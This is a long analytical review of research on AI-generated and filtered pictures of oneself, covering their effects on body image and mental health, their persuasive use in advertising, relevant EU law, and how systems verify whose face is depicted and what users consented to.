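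A woman who envies a model can remind herself that the model has different bones, a personal trainer and a professional retoucher. An altered picture of herself is harder to dismiss, because the face is hers except for what the software changed. She may start to see each change as a correction her face needs. A new haircut also lets her compare two versions of herself, but in that case the improved version is real.

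The resemblance might also help her. She may decide that she could look like the picture, or that she nearly does already. Both reactions are plausible, so only experiments can show which is more common.

### A slimmer face

Makenzie Schroeder, a researcher at the University of Missouri, became interested in altered self-images after watching a TikTok video in which a woman digitally shrank her body, called the result her ideal and said it motivated her to lose weight. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment Schroeder then ran with Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz. They randomly assigned 187 adults, mostly women and with an average age of 36, to three groups. One group applied a face-slimming filter to their own image, another watched a video of someone else using the filter, and the third applied a filter that only tinted their own image blue.

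Participants then answered questions about dysmorphic thoughts, or excessive worry about flaws in one's appearance. For example, they said how much they agreed that having exactly the looks they wanted would make them much happier. Other questions covered their wish to lose weight, the gap between their current and ideal bodies, how much their looks mattered to their sense of who they were, and their attitudes to fat people. Finally, they said whether they preferred their filtered image to their real appearance.

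People who had slimmed their own faces scored worse than both other groups on all of these measures. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, reports that anti-fat attitudes were 11% stronger among those who used the filter, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's answers normally vary.

The filter was fairly subtle and only narrowed the face, yet people wanted to lose weight after using it. The group with the blue tint also looked at their own faces, so looking at oneself can't fully explain the result. The people who watched a video didn't operate a filter, so some of the difference between them and the first group may come from doing the editing rather than from whose face it was. People who have just slimmed their own face can also guess why a researcher is asking about their weight. Participants answered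 soon after using the filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether they still felt that way the next day.

### Your face on a celebrity

An earlier experiment in China had nearly the opposite result. ZAO, a face-swapping app, became the country's most downloaded app in August 2019, and one popular type of video put users' faces on extremely attractive actresses. In *I Found a More Attractive Deepfaked Self*, Wu, Ma and Zhang (2021) randomly assigned 128 women aged 18 to 31 to watch ten celebrity videos, either with their own face swapped in or with the celebrity's face unchanged.

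| Women's view of their own | After videos with their own face | After ordinary celebrity videos |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attractiveness | Rose | No clear change |
| Facial features | Satisfaction rose | Satisfaction fell |
| Body shape | No clear change | No clear change |

The conference version, *If I Were the Attractive Celebrity*, reports a medium-sized difference between the groups. Group membership accounted for about 9% of the variation in satisfaction that remained after a statistical adjustment. The paper calls the outcome "body satisfaction", but the journal version found no change in how women felt about their body shape, so the improvement seems to have been in how they felt about their faces.

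Before the experiment, Wu, Ma and Zhang thought a woman might notice how much better the celebrity's body was than her own, or might enjoy imagining a more attractive self. Both seem to have happened. Comparing their looks with the celebrity's made women somewhat less satisfied with their faces, but the videos also gave them the sense of an "attractive possible self", and this outweighed the comparison. The researchers suggest that deepfakes might help to treat people with a disturbed body image, but ten short videos are far from enough to show this.

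### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that women who saw their own faces in the Chinese experiment did better only because the comparison group watched beautiful strangers, which made that group less satisfied with their own faces. But the women who saw themselves also felt better than they had at the start. Niu found a benefit with a stricter comparison, too, in which 205 female students in China saw themselves through either a beauty filter or a regular camera. Those with the filter reported better moods and thought more highly of their looks, and the more the filter seemed to improve their looks, the better they felt. However, their scores did not improve on a test designed to measure self-esteem without asking about it, so the boost may have been superficial.

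What the software changed probably matters more. Beauty filters smooth the skin and enlarge the eyes, and according to Niu, young Chinese women's concerns about their appearance stem even more from their facial features than from their weight, so her participants saw an improvement in something they cared about a great deal. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's filter made people look thinner, which may have reminded them of their weight. The celebrity videos put women's faces on admired bodies, which didn't improve how they felt about their own shape.

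The researchers also asked different questions. Those in China mostly asked women how attractive they felt, whereas Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked people how much they wanted to change. A woman can feel attractive after seeing a flattering picture of herself and still want to lose weight. The experiments may therefore not conflict, but confirming this would require a study that asked the same people both sets of questions.

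Feeling good at first may also be a poor guide to later effects. *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations between processing biases and life* reports that editing immediately made both men and women more satisfied with their selfies. But women who processed their unedited selfies quickly but preferred the edited ones tended to be less satisfied with their lives. This doesn't show whether editing made anyone unhappy, which would require following people over time.

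### A year of editing selfies

*Editing selfies, eroding satisfaction* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,160 Chinese women aged 16 to 43 three times over a year. Each time, the women reported how often and how heavily they edited photos and how satisfied they were with their bodies.

An ordinary survey might find that people who edit their photos heavily dislike their bodies, but they may have felt that way since childhood. Feng and colleagues therefore compared each woman with herself, testing whether, six months after editing more than usual, she was less satisfied with her body than usual.

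On average, women who edited more were less satisfied six months later. When editing went up by one standard deviation, later satisfaction was lower by 0.25 to 0.45 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. Feng and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which editing and dissatisfaction reinforce each other, but the evidence that dissatisfaction leads to more editing was weaker. Women who became less satisfied edited more between the second and third surveys, but not between the first and second.

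The study gets closer to cause and effect than a single survey can because it shows which change came first, and stable differences between women, such as upbringing or temperament, can't explain the results. Something that changed during the year could still explain them. For example, a woman who leaves her husband and joins a dating app might edit more photos, then feel worse about her body six months later because of how the dates went. The researchers accounted for some other influences, including how much women compared their looks with others' on social media, but they couldn't measure everything. To settle the matter, someone would have to randomly assign women to edit their selfies or leave them unedited.

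People also commonly edit selfies to post them, so the reactions they get may cause some of the harm. A woman who makes a picture only for herself doesn't get those reactions, and the results may not apply to her.

Some people say that editing came first. University of Newcastle's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives* quotes Freya, aged 20, who started editing her body in photos, then "wanted to change it in real life" and decided to get filler in her lips and cheeks. People aren't always right about why they want something, but her account fits the order in the survey.

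### Does it help to know that AI made the picture?

*Filtering Trust* (2026) tested whether telling people that pictures are AI-generated protects them. The researchers showed 296 women who regularly used social media ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators, and told some of the women, chosen at random, that AI had made the pictures. Both groups were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards on two measures, and the drop did not clearly differ between them. The women who were told about the AI lost more trust in technology.

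Every woman saw the pictures, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions about their bodies twice. That doesn't undermine the comparison between the informed and uninformed groups, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit from being informed. Platforms also apply labels unevenly. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026, but the bodies may not be* (2026) notes that TikTok encourages creators to label AI content, but posts probably made with AI still appear without a label.

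The women in *Filtering Trust* were looking at pictures of other people. Someone who asks for a slimmer picture of herself already knows where it came from, so a label gives her no new information. Labels work by correcting false beliefs, which is why telling people about doctored videos helped them stop believing in events that never happened, but a woman can prefer the picture to her reflection without believing anything false. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants applied the filter themselves and still felt worse.

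### Eating disorders

The most direct experiment would be to show patients with anorexia a slimmer version of themselves, but researchers have good reason not to run it. The virtual reality work with patients' own bodies, described earlier, is meant for supervised treatment. The closest experimental evidence is therefore that a slimming filter made ordinary adults want to lose weight. That wish was probably harmless for most of them, but it could be dangerous for someone who is already underweight.

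*Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* (2026), a research digest, reports that "thinspiration" and "fitspiration" posts, which promote thin or fit bodies, encouraged restrictive eating. These posts typically show other people, and a clinician might reasonably expect a thinner picture of the patient herself to be more harmful. It gives her a personal target, and if she reaches it, software can always produce a thinner one.

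Pictures that make people look fatter may not be safe either. RNZ's *TikTok pulls problematic 'chubby filter'* quotes an expert who had heard that people were using such a filter in 2025 to scare themselves into eating less. This is hearsay, but it fits the suspicion that fear of gaining weight motivated some of the exercise in the virtual reality experiments.

No published case reports seem to describe an eating disorder that started or worsened because a patient saw an AI picture of themselves. This isn't very reassuring, because doctors may not have been asking about such pictures.

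### Body dysmorphic disorder

People with body dysmorphic disorder are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Yaich, Bey and colleagues (2026), in *Body Dysmorphic Disorder or Psychosis*, note that many patients hold these beliefs with delusional conviction. A man who is certain his nose is grotesque might see a synthetic picture of himself with a smaller nose as proof that he was right. He could also ask for a slightly different nose every evening and never be satisfied.

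This argument is based on how the disorder works, and experiments have not tested it on patients. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz did increase dysmorphic thoughts in volunteers by using a filter, but briefly worrying about one's looks is not the same as having the disorder.

Surveys provide some support. *Photo editing on Instagram* cites evidence that people who edit their photos have more symptoms of the disorder and are more accepting of cosmetic surgery. The symptoms may have come first, though, since someone who hates their nose has a reason to edit it.

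### Depression

The evidence on depression is thinner still, and none of the work cited here shows what happens when a depressed person sees an idealised version of themselves. Niu's filter improved mood, but it was tested on students rather than patients. According to Reynolds, repeated comparison with a filtered self might contribute to anxiety and depression, but Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz measured effects on body image and attitudes to weight. Niu also cites research in which people who disliked their appearance had lower self-esteem and, in turn, more depression.

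A depressed person may be more likely to look for ways they fall short. If so, they would tend to contrast themselves with a better-looking, more cheerful version rather than identify with it, and the picture most likely to please a healthy user could be the wrong one for them. The depressed patients who improved after comforting themselves in virtual reality aren't evidence against this, because the scene did not make them look better.

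### Mania and psychosis

Wilkins's *Woman Suffers AI Psychosis After Obsessively Generating AI Images of Herself* retells a Newsweek essay in which Caitlin Ner describes her mania and psychosis in detail. Ner was successfully treating her bipolar disorder when she took a job at a startup that made an AI image generator. She spent more than nine hours a day writing prompts for early systems from 2023. After months of looking at impossibly slim figures, she felt that her own reflection "needed correction".

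One woman's company wanted to attract users interested in fashion, so she began generating pictures of herself as a model. She became obsessed with being thinner and lost sleep making more pictures. She had a manic episode, then psychosis. After seeing a picture of herself on a flying horse, she started to believe she could fly, and voices told her to fly from her balcony. She nearly jumped, but turned to friends and family instead. A clinician helped her see that her work had set off the episode, and she left the company.

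Vice's *Looking at Too Many AI Images of Herself Gave This Woman AI* tells the same story, so the two accounts count as one case. Losing sleep can trigger mania, but mania also makes people sleep less and throw themselves into projects, so staying up to make pictures may have been a cause of her illness, an early symptom, or both. She also used the software for far longer each day than someone who makes a few pictures for fun.

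People's delusions have long involved the technology of their time. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed in 1810 that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In the largest recent group of patients it describes, 104 of the 201 with delusions had some that involved technology. These figures describe the content of delusions and don't show that technology made anyone ill. Someone in a manic state might decide that she can fly even if she has never seen a picture of herself flying.

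Still, nobody could show Matthews an air loom, whereas Ner had a picture of herself in the air. Seeing the picture plausibly made the idea more convincing. Bokhari and colleagues found that the evidence on AI and delusions is mostly about chatbots, and they mention image generators only as a theme that doctors might encounter in future. They also cite a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use generative AI intensively. The survey can't show whether the risk came before the heavy use, but it suggests that people like Ner may be overrepresented among heavy users.

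We can't tell from Ner's case how common such episodes are. Nobody knows how many people have become ill after making AI pictures of themselves, or how many of those would have become ill anyway.

### Children and teenagers

Participants in the filter and face-swap experiments were adults or university students. Feng and colleagues also included 16- and 17-year-olds, but the overall results combine them with women as old as 43. Reynolds points out that many of Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants had not grown up with filters. People who have always been able to edit their faces might be used to seeing themselves altered, or might find their real faces harder to accept.

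*Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* reports that taking and editing selfies harms children's body image more than posting them does. If that is right, a picture a girl makes in private could harm her without any comments from classmates. The digest also reports that likes and comments can strengthen or weaken a photo's effect.

There are reasons for extra caution with children even without better data. A 12-year-old's body is already changing, and a picture of her with an adult model's figure sets a standard she can't meet now and may never meet. Beauty filters tend to lighten skin, according to the digest, and Reynolds adds that many slim the nose or widen the eyes. A black or Asian child who asks to look "nicer" might get back a whiter version of herself. Children may also form false memories, as some did in the whale experiment.

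### Which pictures carry the risk

A slimmer body is the riskiest feature for which there is experimental evidence, and users can get one without asking. Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026), in *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, found that AI-generated pictures of athletes had exaggerated and probably impossible bodies. A woman who asks to see herself finishing a marathon may be thinking about running, but if the system gives her a body like that, the picture is also about her weight. The fitness videos described earlier had this problem by design.

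Pictures of an attainable skill are much less worrying if they don't alter the user's body. Someone who watches herself give a good presentation may still compare herself unfavourably with the version on screen, but she can practise presenting. The main danger is the kind of discouragement that one participant in the four-week fitness study described. Showing a smaller improvement might avoid it.

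Impossible scenes, such as the user riding a dragon, are harmless for most people because nobody feels inadequate for being unable to do the impossible. The exception is people experiencing mania. YouTube suggests a video of the user flying above the clouds, which would amuse almost anyone but would be a terrible thing to show someone who hasn't slept for three nights and feels invincible.

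## Can your own face be used to persuade you?

People tend to like an unfamiliar brand more when an advertisement shows them using it, even if they can tell that their face was pasted in, though the experiments measured opinions and stated intentions rather than purchases. Secretly blending some of a person's features into a stranger's face is a subtler method, but the evidence that it works is weaker.

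### Why people favour what involves them

People remember things better when they relate them to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. For example, someone who asks whether each word in a list describes them will usually remember more of the words than someone who checks which ones are in capitals. People also tend to like things more when they relate them to themselves. Dimofte, a marketing researcher, gives the usual explanation that people know a lot about themselves and associate much of it with good things, so new information has plenty to attach to and picks up some of the good feeling.

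If that is right, the effect should be weaker in people who think badly of themselves. For example, an ad that shows a depressed man his own face next to a bottle of aftershave may not make him more likely to buy it.

However, the connection to the self can be arbitrary. Perkins and Forehand (2011) found that simply associating people with invented brands made them like those brands more and choose them more often. So a face is only one way to make the connection, though an unusually direct one.

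### Your face in the advertisement

Ahn and Bailenson (2011), in *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments*, used imaging software to put participants' heads on the people in advertisements for invented brands, for example on someone holding up a soft drink. Participants thought better of a brand, and were more inclined to buy it, when they saw themselves, rather than a stranger, endorsing it. Photographs persuaded them more than text did.

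Bailenson adds in his popular account that participants remembered the brands better and could easily tell that their faces had been put in. The abstract of the original paper covers attitudes and purchase intentions but not memory. His article also simplifies other experiments from his laboratory, so the claim about memory is less secure than the one about liking. Invented brands are easy to promote in a laboratory because nobody has an opinion of them yet. A picture of yourself with a cola you have drunk for 20 years would presumably change your opinion of it much less.

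*Embodied Consumption*, a conference proposal by Ahn and Bailenson edited by Yáng and Chattopadhyay (2010), describes two virtual reality experiments that looked at why this happens. In the first, participants looked down and saw a brand name on their own virtual shirt, while a figure across the room wore a different brand. They preferred the brand on their own shirt. In the second, as in the soft-drink experiment mentioned earlier, participants preferred the brand on their own figure when they controlled it. Those who controlled the other figure preferred its brand instead, so control mattered more than which figure was supposed to be them.

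This might mean that generated videos would persuade poorly, since the user only watches them, although the doctored photographs worked without anyone controlling the people in them. Perhaps people recognise a photo of their own face at once but need to move an assigned figure before they think of it as themselves. A realistic AI video shows the user's face but gives them no control over it, so we can't tell from these experiments how well it would sell a soft drink.

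Later studies suggest that the viewer's picture works better if the advertisement also includes their name or if they make it themselves. *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* reports two experiments. In the first, with 63 people, advertisements for unfamiliar brands were more effective with the viewer's picture and name than with the picture alone. The second, with 75 people, compared advertisements that participants had made of themselves with ones that others had made of them. For existing brands, people related the advertisement to themselves more if they had made it. People who related to it more also felt that the brand suited them better, and they liked the brand more.

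This result matters for AI systems because a user who types "me on a beach in these sunglasses" is making the advertisement themselves. It hints that a picture is more persuasive to someone who asked for it, though we might expect it to be less so.

*Self-endorsing effect of brand filters*, a master's thesis (Yang, 2018), addresses the objection that people may just be responding to a photo they like. In one experiment, participants chose the photo of themselves that appeared with a brand's filter, and in another, the experimenter took it on the spot. Overall, people were more inclined to buy when they saw themselves with the filter than when they saw a stranger with it.

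Ahn and Bailenson (2014), in *Self-endorsed advertisements*, conclude that even the slightest connection between the real and the virtual self makes a message more persuasive. They also say that companies had begun investing in the technique despite limited research. LinkedIn was an early user. According to Bailenson, it put applicants' own photographs into job advertisements so that they could see themselves at the company. People who say they would buy something may not do so, however, and these results don't show how many extra bottles an advertiser would sell.

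### Your features in someone else's face

In the Stanford studies of voters, Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues blended participants' photographs with those of politicians, without the participants' knowledge. According to Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, one study used the Florida politicians Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, another used George Bush and John Kerry, and a third used eight possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election, some much better known than others. The researchers concluded that voters prefer candidates who resemble them. The commentator at Good Authority found the studies interesting but thought they also showed how little a candidate's appearance can influence the outcome of an election.

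Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) are harsher in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, saying that only one of the voter experiments found a straightforward effect of resemblance. The others found interactions, meaning that resemblance seemed to matter only for some voters or candidates, and these patterns did not replicate reliably. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will often find one in which there seems to be an effect.

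Giang and colleagues then ran their own test with 58 students. They made faces that were 40% the participant and 60% a stranger, and used them as partners' faces in a game where participants could invest money with partners who might cooperate or cheat. The resemblance was strong, as independent raters thought the participants and their blends looked more closely related than real parents and children did. Yet participants did not invest more with partners who resembled them, like those partners more, or become more likely to remember them as honest. Earlier research with the same game had found that smiling partners attracted more investment, so the game could detect an effect of appearance.

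Participants recognised the blended faces better afterwards but did not like them more. The better recognition fits the self-reference effect, which covers both memory and liking, although Giang and colleagues attribute it to people's long familiarity with their own faces.

Other researchers have found that resemblance affects trust. Many of them showed people several versions of one face and made them pick the most trustworthy. Giang and colleagues object that this leaves people with only resemblance to judge by, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. *Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females*, a later study of opposite-sex faces, used trust ratings instead. As the researchers made the faces more individual, participants trusted them less if the features came from someone else, but about as much as before if the features were their own. In that study, resemblance seems to have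 prevented distrust rather than created trust.

These results are too mixed to support *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) in presenting the gain in trust as established. The paper warns that advertisers could use AI agents that capture a user's features and subtly blend them into the agent's face. Its broader worry is more convincing. The same agent could have a detailed profile of the user, read their expression and tone of voice, and change its tactics mid-conversation. An agent with those abilities may not need to resemble the user to persuade them.

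Too much resemblance also seems to make a face less persuasive. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Inside the Journal of Advertising Research* summarises a study by Arno De Caigny and Gudrun Roose in which people became more willing to buy as an AI-generated face looked more like their own, up to about 57% similarity. Beyond that, purchase intentions fell. The figure depends on how the researchers measured similarity, so advertisers shouldn't treat it as a universal threshold. The drop fits the earlier evidence that avatars with the viewer's own face seem more uncanny, which the 2025 review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* also reports.

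These findings are hard to reconcile with the billboard results, where a complete likeness of the participant worked well. One difference is that the billboard openly showed the participant, and a picture of yourself is less unsettling than a stranger who looks almost exactly like you. A talking AI version of you may still be unsettling, because it looks like you but expresses opinions about a product, such as yoghurt, that may not be yours.

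### Pictures that nobody requested

In January 2025, a man scrolling through Instagram found a slideshow he had not asked for, showing him in a maze of mirrors. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* reports that he had earlier uploaded selfies to an image generator made by Meta, Instagram's owner. The post was labelled "Imagined for you", and its caption invited him to imagine himself reflecting on life in an endless maze "where you're the main focus". He assumed Instagram was using his face in advertisements aimed at him. Other people on Reddit assumed he had made the story up, until Meta confirmed it.

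Meta objected to the word "ad" and said the pictures were a feature it was testing. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Has Started Showing AI-Generated Pictures of Users*, the company said it could generate them only for people who had added photos to its "Imagine yourself" feature and accepted the terms. Users could hide a picture or tell the app to stop showing these pictures.

Meta is partly right, because the slideshow didn't sell anyone else's product. But it did promote Meta's own image generator, since users could share the picture or generate another version with a tap. Accepting the terms is also weak consent to a depiction the user didn't ask for. A man who uploads a selfie to see himself as a king has agreed to that picture, but he may reasonably be surprised when more pictures of himself appear in his feed months later.

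In 2024, 404 Media's *Snapchat Reserves the Right to Use AI-Generated Images of Your Face* reported that people who used Snapchat's "My Selfie" tool gave the company the right to put their AI likeness in advertisements. They could refuse through a setting called "See My Selfie in Ads", but 404 Media found it switched on by default. The terms show that Snapchat wanted the option of running such advertisements, though not that it ever ran one. The default shows that the company was prepared to treat users who had never opened the settings as having agreed.

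### What counts as manipulation

A definition of manipulation should include influence that people can see. If it covered only hidden influence, it would include the blended politicians but not the billboards, which worked even though participants could see the trick. A company could also avoid meeting the definition by labeling the picture as AI-generated.

A better definition is that a self-depiction is manipulative if somebody uses it to steer the user's choice in a way that doesn't depend on giving them a good reason, and for a purpose the user hasn't adopted. The first condition is needed because an honest shop assistant isn't a manipulator just for wanting a sale, and the second because a hypnotist isn't one for helping a client who asked to stop smoking.

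Suppose a woman asks for a video of herself giving next week's presentation calmly. The generated video isn't evidence that she can do it, so it gives her no good reason to feel more confident. But she wants to become calmer and chose this way of trying, so the video may mislead her about her ability without manipulating her. If the system put a sponsor's laptop on the lectern, it would also be pursuing the sponsor's goal, which her request doesn't cover.

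A try-on picture in an online shop is harder to judge. The shop wants to sell a pair of glasses, and the customer wants to know whether they suit him. An accurate picture shows him whether they do, which is a good reason to buy them or not. Seeing himself in the glasses may also make him like them more for no good reason, but that happens with a mirror in an ordinary shop too. The picture would be manipulative if the software changed anything except the glasses. If it also smooths his skin and narrows his jaw, he will credit the glasses with the improvement.

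The third example, an unrequested picture of the user looking happier with a product, meets both parts of the definition. The system generated the smile because the prompt specified one, so the smile is not evidence that the product would make the user happy. The picture also serves the advertiser's purpose.

An advertiser could reply that nearly every advertisement shows a happy person with a product, and ask why showing me smiling at a bowl of cereal is manipulative if showing an actor doing it isn't. One possible answer is that both are manipulative, but using my face is more so because it has a stronger effect on me. I find this persuasive up to a point, but the measured effects don't obviously justify treating the two very differently.

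A second answer is that, whatever the size of the effect, the advertiser is using a photograph the user supplied for another purpose to try to overcome a resistance the user might have wanted to keep.

Using someone's own face to persuade him raises this concern even when the cause is good. Ahn and Bailenson suggest using people's likenesses in public service announcements, and a health agency might show a smoker a picture of himself with a ruined face. The agency is helping with his own goal if he has said that he wants to quit, but otherwise it is steering him towards someone else's, however sensible. The picture might still be justified, particularly if it accurately shows what smoking does, because then it also gives him a reason to quit.

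### Talking yourself into it

Users may be able to do all this to themselves, without an advertiser. Andrew Deutsch calls propaganda that people direct at themselves "propagandi". Suppose a man is wondering whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. Every evening he generates a video of himself greeting customers in a packed dining room. By the end of the month the plan feels familiar and attractive, but he knows no more about the restaurant's finances.

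This is better described as self-deception than manipulation, as defined above, because the purpose is his own. He would come closest to manipulating himself by trying to influence a later self who would object, for instance by making the videos because he knows he will have doubts on the day he has to sign.

People also do this harmlessly. A runner who watches a generated video of herself finishing a marathon before each training session is trying to influence her later self, who will probably be grateful. She still has to train, and she will soon find out from training how fit she is, whereas the investor doesn't find out he was wrong until his money is gone.

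A company can also prompt what looks like self-persuasion. A car maker's app could suggest "See yourself in this car" and leave the user to tap, as YouTube does with its "Add me to this scene" button. The experiment with self-made advertisements gives sellers a reason to prefer this arrangement, so a tap is weak evidence that the purpose was the user's own.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Two of these bans could cover self-depictions.

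| | Manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision | Materially distorts it |
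| Harm | Significant harm, either caused or reasonably likely | Significant harm, either caused or reasonably likely |

Either ban can apply when a company distorts someone's behaviour without meaning to. But every condition in a ban's column has to be met, which excludes most of the examples above. Secretly blending a user's face into a sales agent's might well count as a subliminal or manipulative technique, but if it only leads the user to buy a soft drink they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, the harm is trivial and the ban doesn't apply. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, common and legitimate advertising practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws.

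The recitals describe significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on someone's physical health, mental health or finances, including harm that builds up over time. An app could reach that level by using a man's likeness to talk him out of his life savings, or by damaging a user's health through hundreds of pictures, even if none would have mattered alone.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits the worst cases better, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. For example, an app that sells appetite suppressants might show a 15-year-old girl unrequested pictures of herself looking thinner. Her age is a listed vulnerability, and the likely harm is serious. Anorexia could qualify as a disability, since the Act relies on a definition that includes long-term mental impairments. Ordinary insecurity about one's looks probably wouldn't qualify, although an advertiser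 could exploit it just as easily.

European consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices that distort people's buying decisions, and it does not require proof of significant harm. That makes it a more likely remedy for a try-on picture that flatters the customer's jaw.

Even in the case of the 15-year-old, a regulator would have to show that the pictures were reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In the slimming-filter experiment, adults soon wanted to lose weight, but that doesn't show that significant harm was likely. The best evidence might come from the company, if it had tested which pictures sold the most pills.

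## How can a system tell whose face it is, and what has the user agreed to?

A system can establish with fair confidence that a live person took part in recording their own likeness, but that doesn't establish who is typing a request a month later or what the person recorded thought they were agreeing to. The case for treating self-depictions more leniently than other deepfakes depends on the requester being the subject. But a man who wants a humiliating video of his former girlfriend can pose as her by uploading her photo and writing in the first person.

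### Ways of checking

Taking the user's word that a face is theirs doesn't reduce their privacy or exclude anyone, but it doesn't prove whose face it is. An uploaded photo adds little evidence, since it shows only that the user has a picture of somebody.

A liveness check requires the user to do something a photo can't. Gemini has users read out numbers that are random, according to Android Authority, so a recording made beforehand would contain the wrong ones. A successful check shows that the person whose face and voice Google recorded was present and cooperated, but it doesn't establish their name or that they own the account.

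Matching compares a new face with a face template, a stored set of numbers computed from a face. YouTube uses this method to search new uploads for AI-altered videos of people who have enrolled. Enrolling takes a government photo ID, a selfie video and a wait of up to five days (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). An AI system could likewise compare each uploaded photo with the user's face template and reject photos of anyone else.

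| Check | What it shows | Cost in privacy | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's word | The user says so | None | Nobody |
| One uploaded photo | The user has a picture of this face | The photo | Almost nobody |
| Liveness check | This person was present and took part | A recording of face and voice | People who can't speak or turn their head, or who cover their face |
| Match with an enrolled face | This is very probably the face that enrolled | A stored template, and perhaps an identity document | People without an accepted document, or whose face has changed |

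Google requires the eyes, nose and mouth to be visible. It allows glasses, but not sunglasses, masks or hats. A woman who wears a face veil would have to take it off. A man who lost his speech in a stroke can't read out the numbers, though he might have more reason than most to want a video of himself talking. These examples are inferred from Google's instructions, and it is unclear how many people such checks exclude in practice.

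People can defeat any of these checks with enough skill or effort. A liveness check is still worth having because it stops someone who has only a photo of another person. It is less effective against a husband who picks up his wife's unlocked phone and uses the avatar she made last month. Repeating the check before every video would help, but most users would find that tiresome.

### Gemini's set-up and the photo upload

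Unlike Gemini's set-up, photo upload in Google Vids has no liveness check, so people could upload someone else's photo. Mehta sees an advantage in letting users upload different photos to get different looks, and reports that the tool "processes and enhances" each one.

Someone who uploads a colleague's photo gets her face but only a stock voice, which should make the video less convincing to people who know her. That limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since strangers don't know what she sounds like.

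An honest user might reasonably prefer the photo method because it gives Google less information about them. However, "enhances" could mean correcting the lighting, which few users would mind, or retouching the face, which would make it look better than the likeness the user asked for.

Google could compare the uploaded photo with the selfie video that it lets people add to their account as a way of signing in. But this option isn't available for Workspace accounts, the kind that businesses use (Google, *Take, manage & use a selfie video*), and Vids is aimed mainly at workplaces. Google would have to start collecting face data from these customers to stop them from using other people's faces.

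### The Muse Image episode

On 7 July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture without any check. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Meta didn't notify the people shown, and anyone who objected had to opt out. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026) describes a CNET reporter who put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague didn't know until someone told her.

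Meta told critics that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. But the critics were complaining about permission, and those protections only restrict what a picture shows, so they would presumably have allowed the pirate picture. People could opt out, but that only helps those who have heard of the feature, and failing to find a setting within a few days of its launch isn't agreement.

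Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called anything other than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launch, and conceded that it had "missed the mark".

Meta removed the tagging but kept the image generator. *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), as revised after the withdrawal, still suggests that users combine a selfie with a holiday photo or see themselves with a trending hairstyle, and it describes no check on whose face they supply. Someone who wants to generate an image of a colleague may only need to save her picture first, though Meta no longer retrieves it for them.

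Meta could have limited tagging to the user's own account. Users could still have depicted themselves, and logging in is some evidence that an account is theirs. But most people's accounts also include pictures of their friends, so the limit wouldn't have fully solved the problem.

### What one "yes" covers

Suppose a woman sets up an avatar and asks for a video of herself giving a speech. She has agreed to that video, but whether she has agreed to anything else depends on the terms she accepted during set-up. According to Android Authority's guide to the set-up, users accept those terms with a single tap on "I agree".

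| What she might agree to | What Google's help page provides |
|---|---|
| This video | She types each request herself |
| Keeping her face data | Google keeps the recordings until she deletes them or leaves them unused for three years |
| Training on it | Google doesn't train its generative models on them, except to address abuse or harm |
| Reuse in new scenes | She can use the avatar in certain Google services, including Gemini and Flow |
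| Sharing | Google doesn't sell the recordings, and shares data with third parties only as its privacy policy permits |

These terms are fairly restrained, though she may not expect that human reviewers can be involved when Google uses her recordings for safety and security. The problem is that she can't accept some of the terms and refuse others. A company can separate such permissions, as YouTube does for likeness detection. Enrolling doesn't allow YouTube to train its detection models on a person's face unless they also tick a separate, optional box, and they can withdraw that consent later.

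Separate permissions matter because companies find new uses for old data. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that Photobucket, a photo storage site, changed its privacy policy so that it could sell pictures from dormant accounts as AI training data. The people who uploaded those pictures had agreed to storage. In *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, Kimery (2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses Meta of using Facebook and Instagram photos to develop face recognition for its glasses, which would be a similar change of use if true.

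Users also have few ways to check whether a company has respected a refusal. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta wants a judge to dismiss a case partly because the plaintiffs can't show that it used their particular photos. That may be a sound legal argument, but hardly any user could show that.

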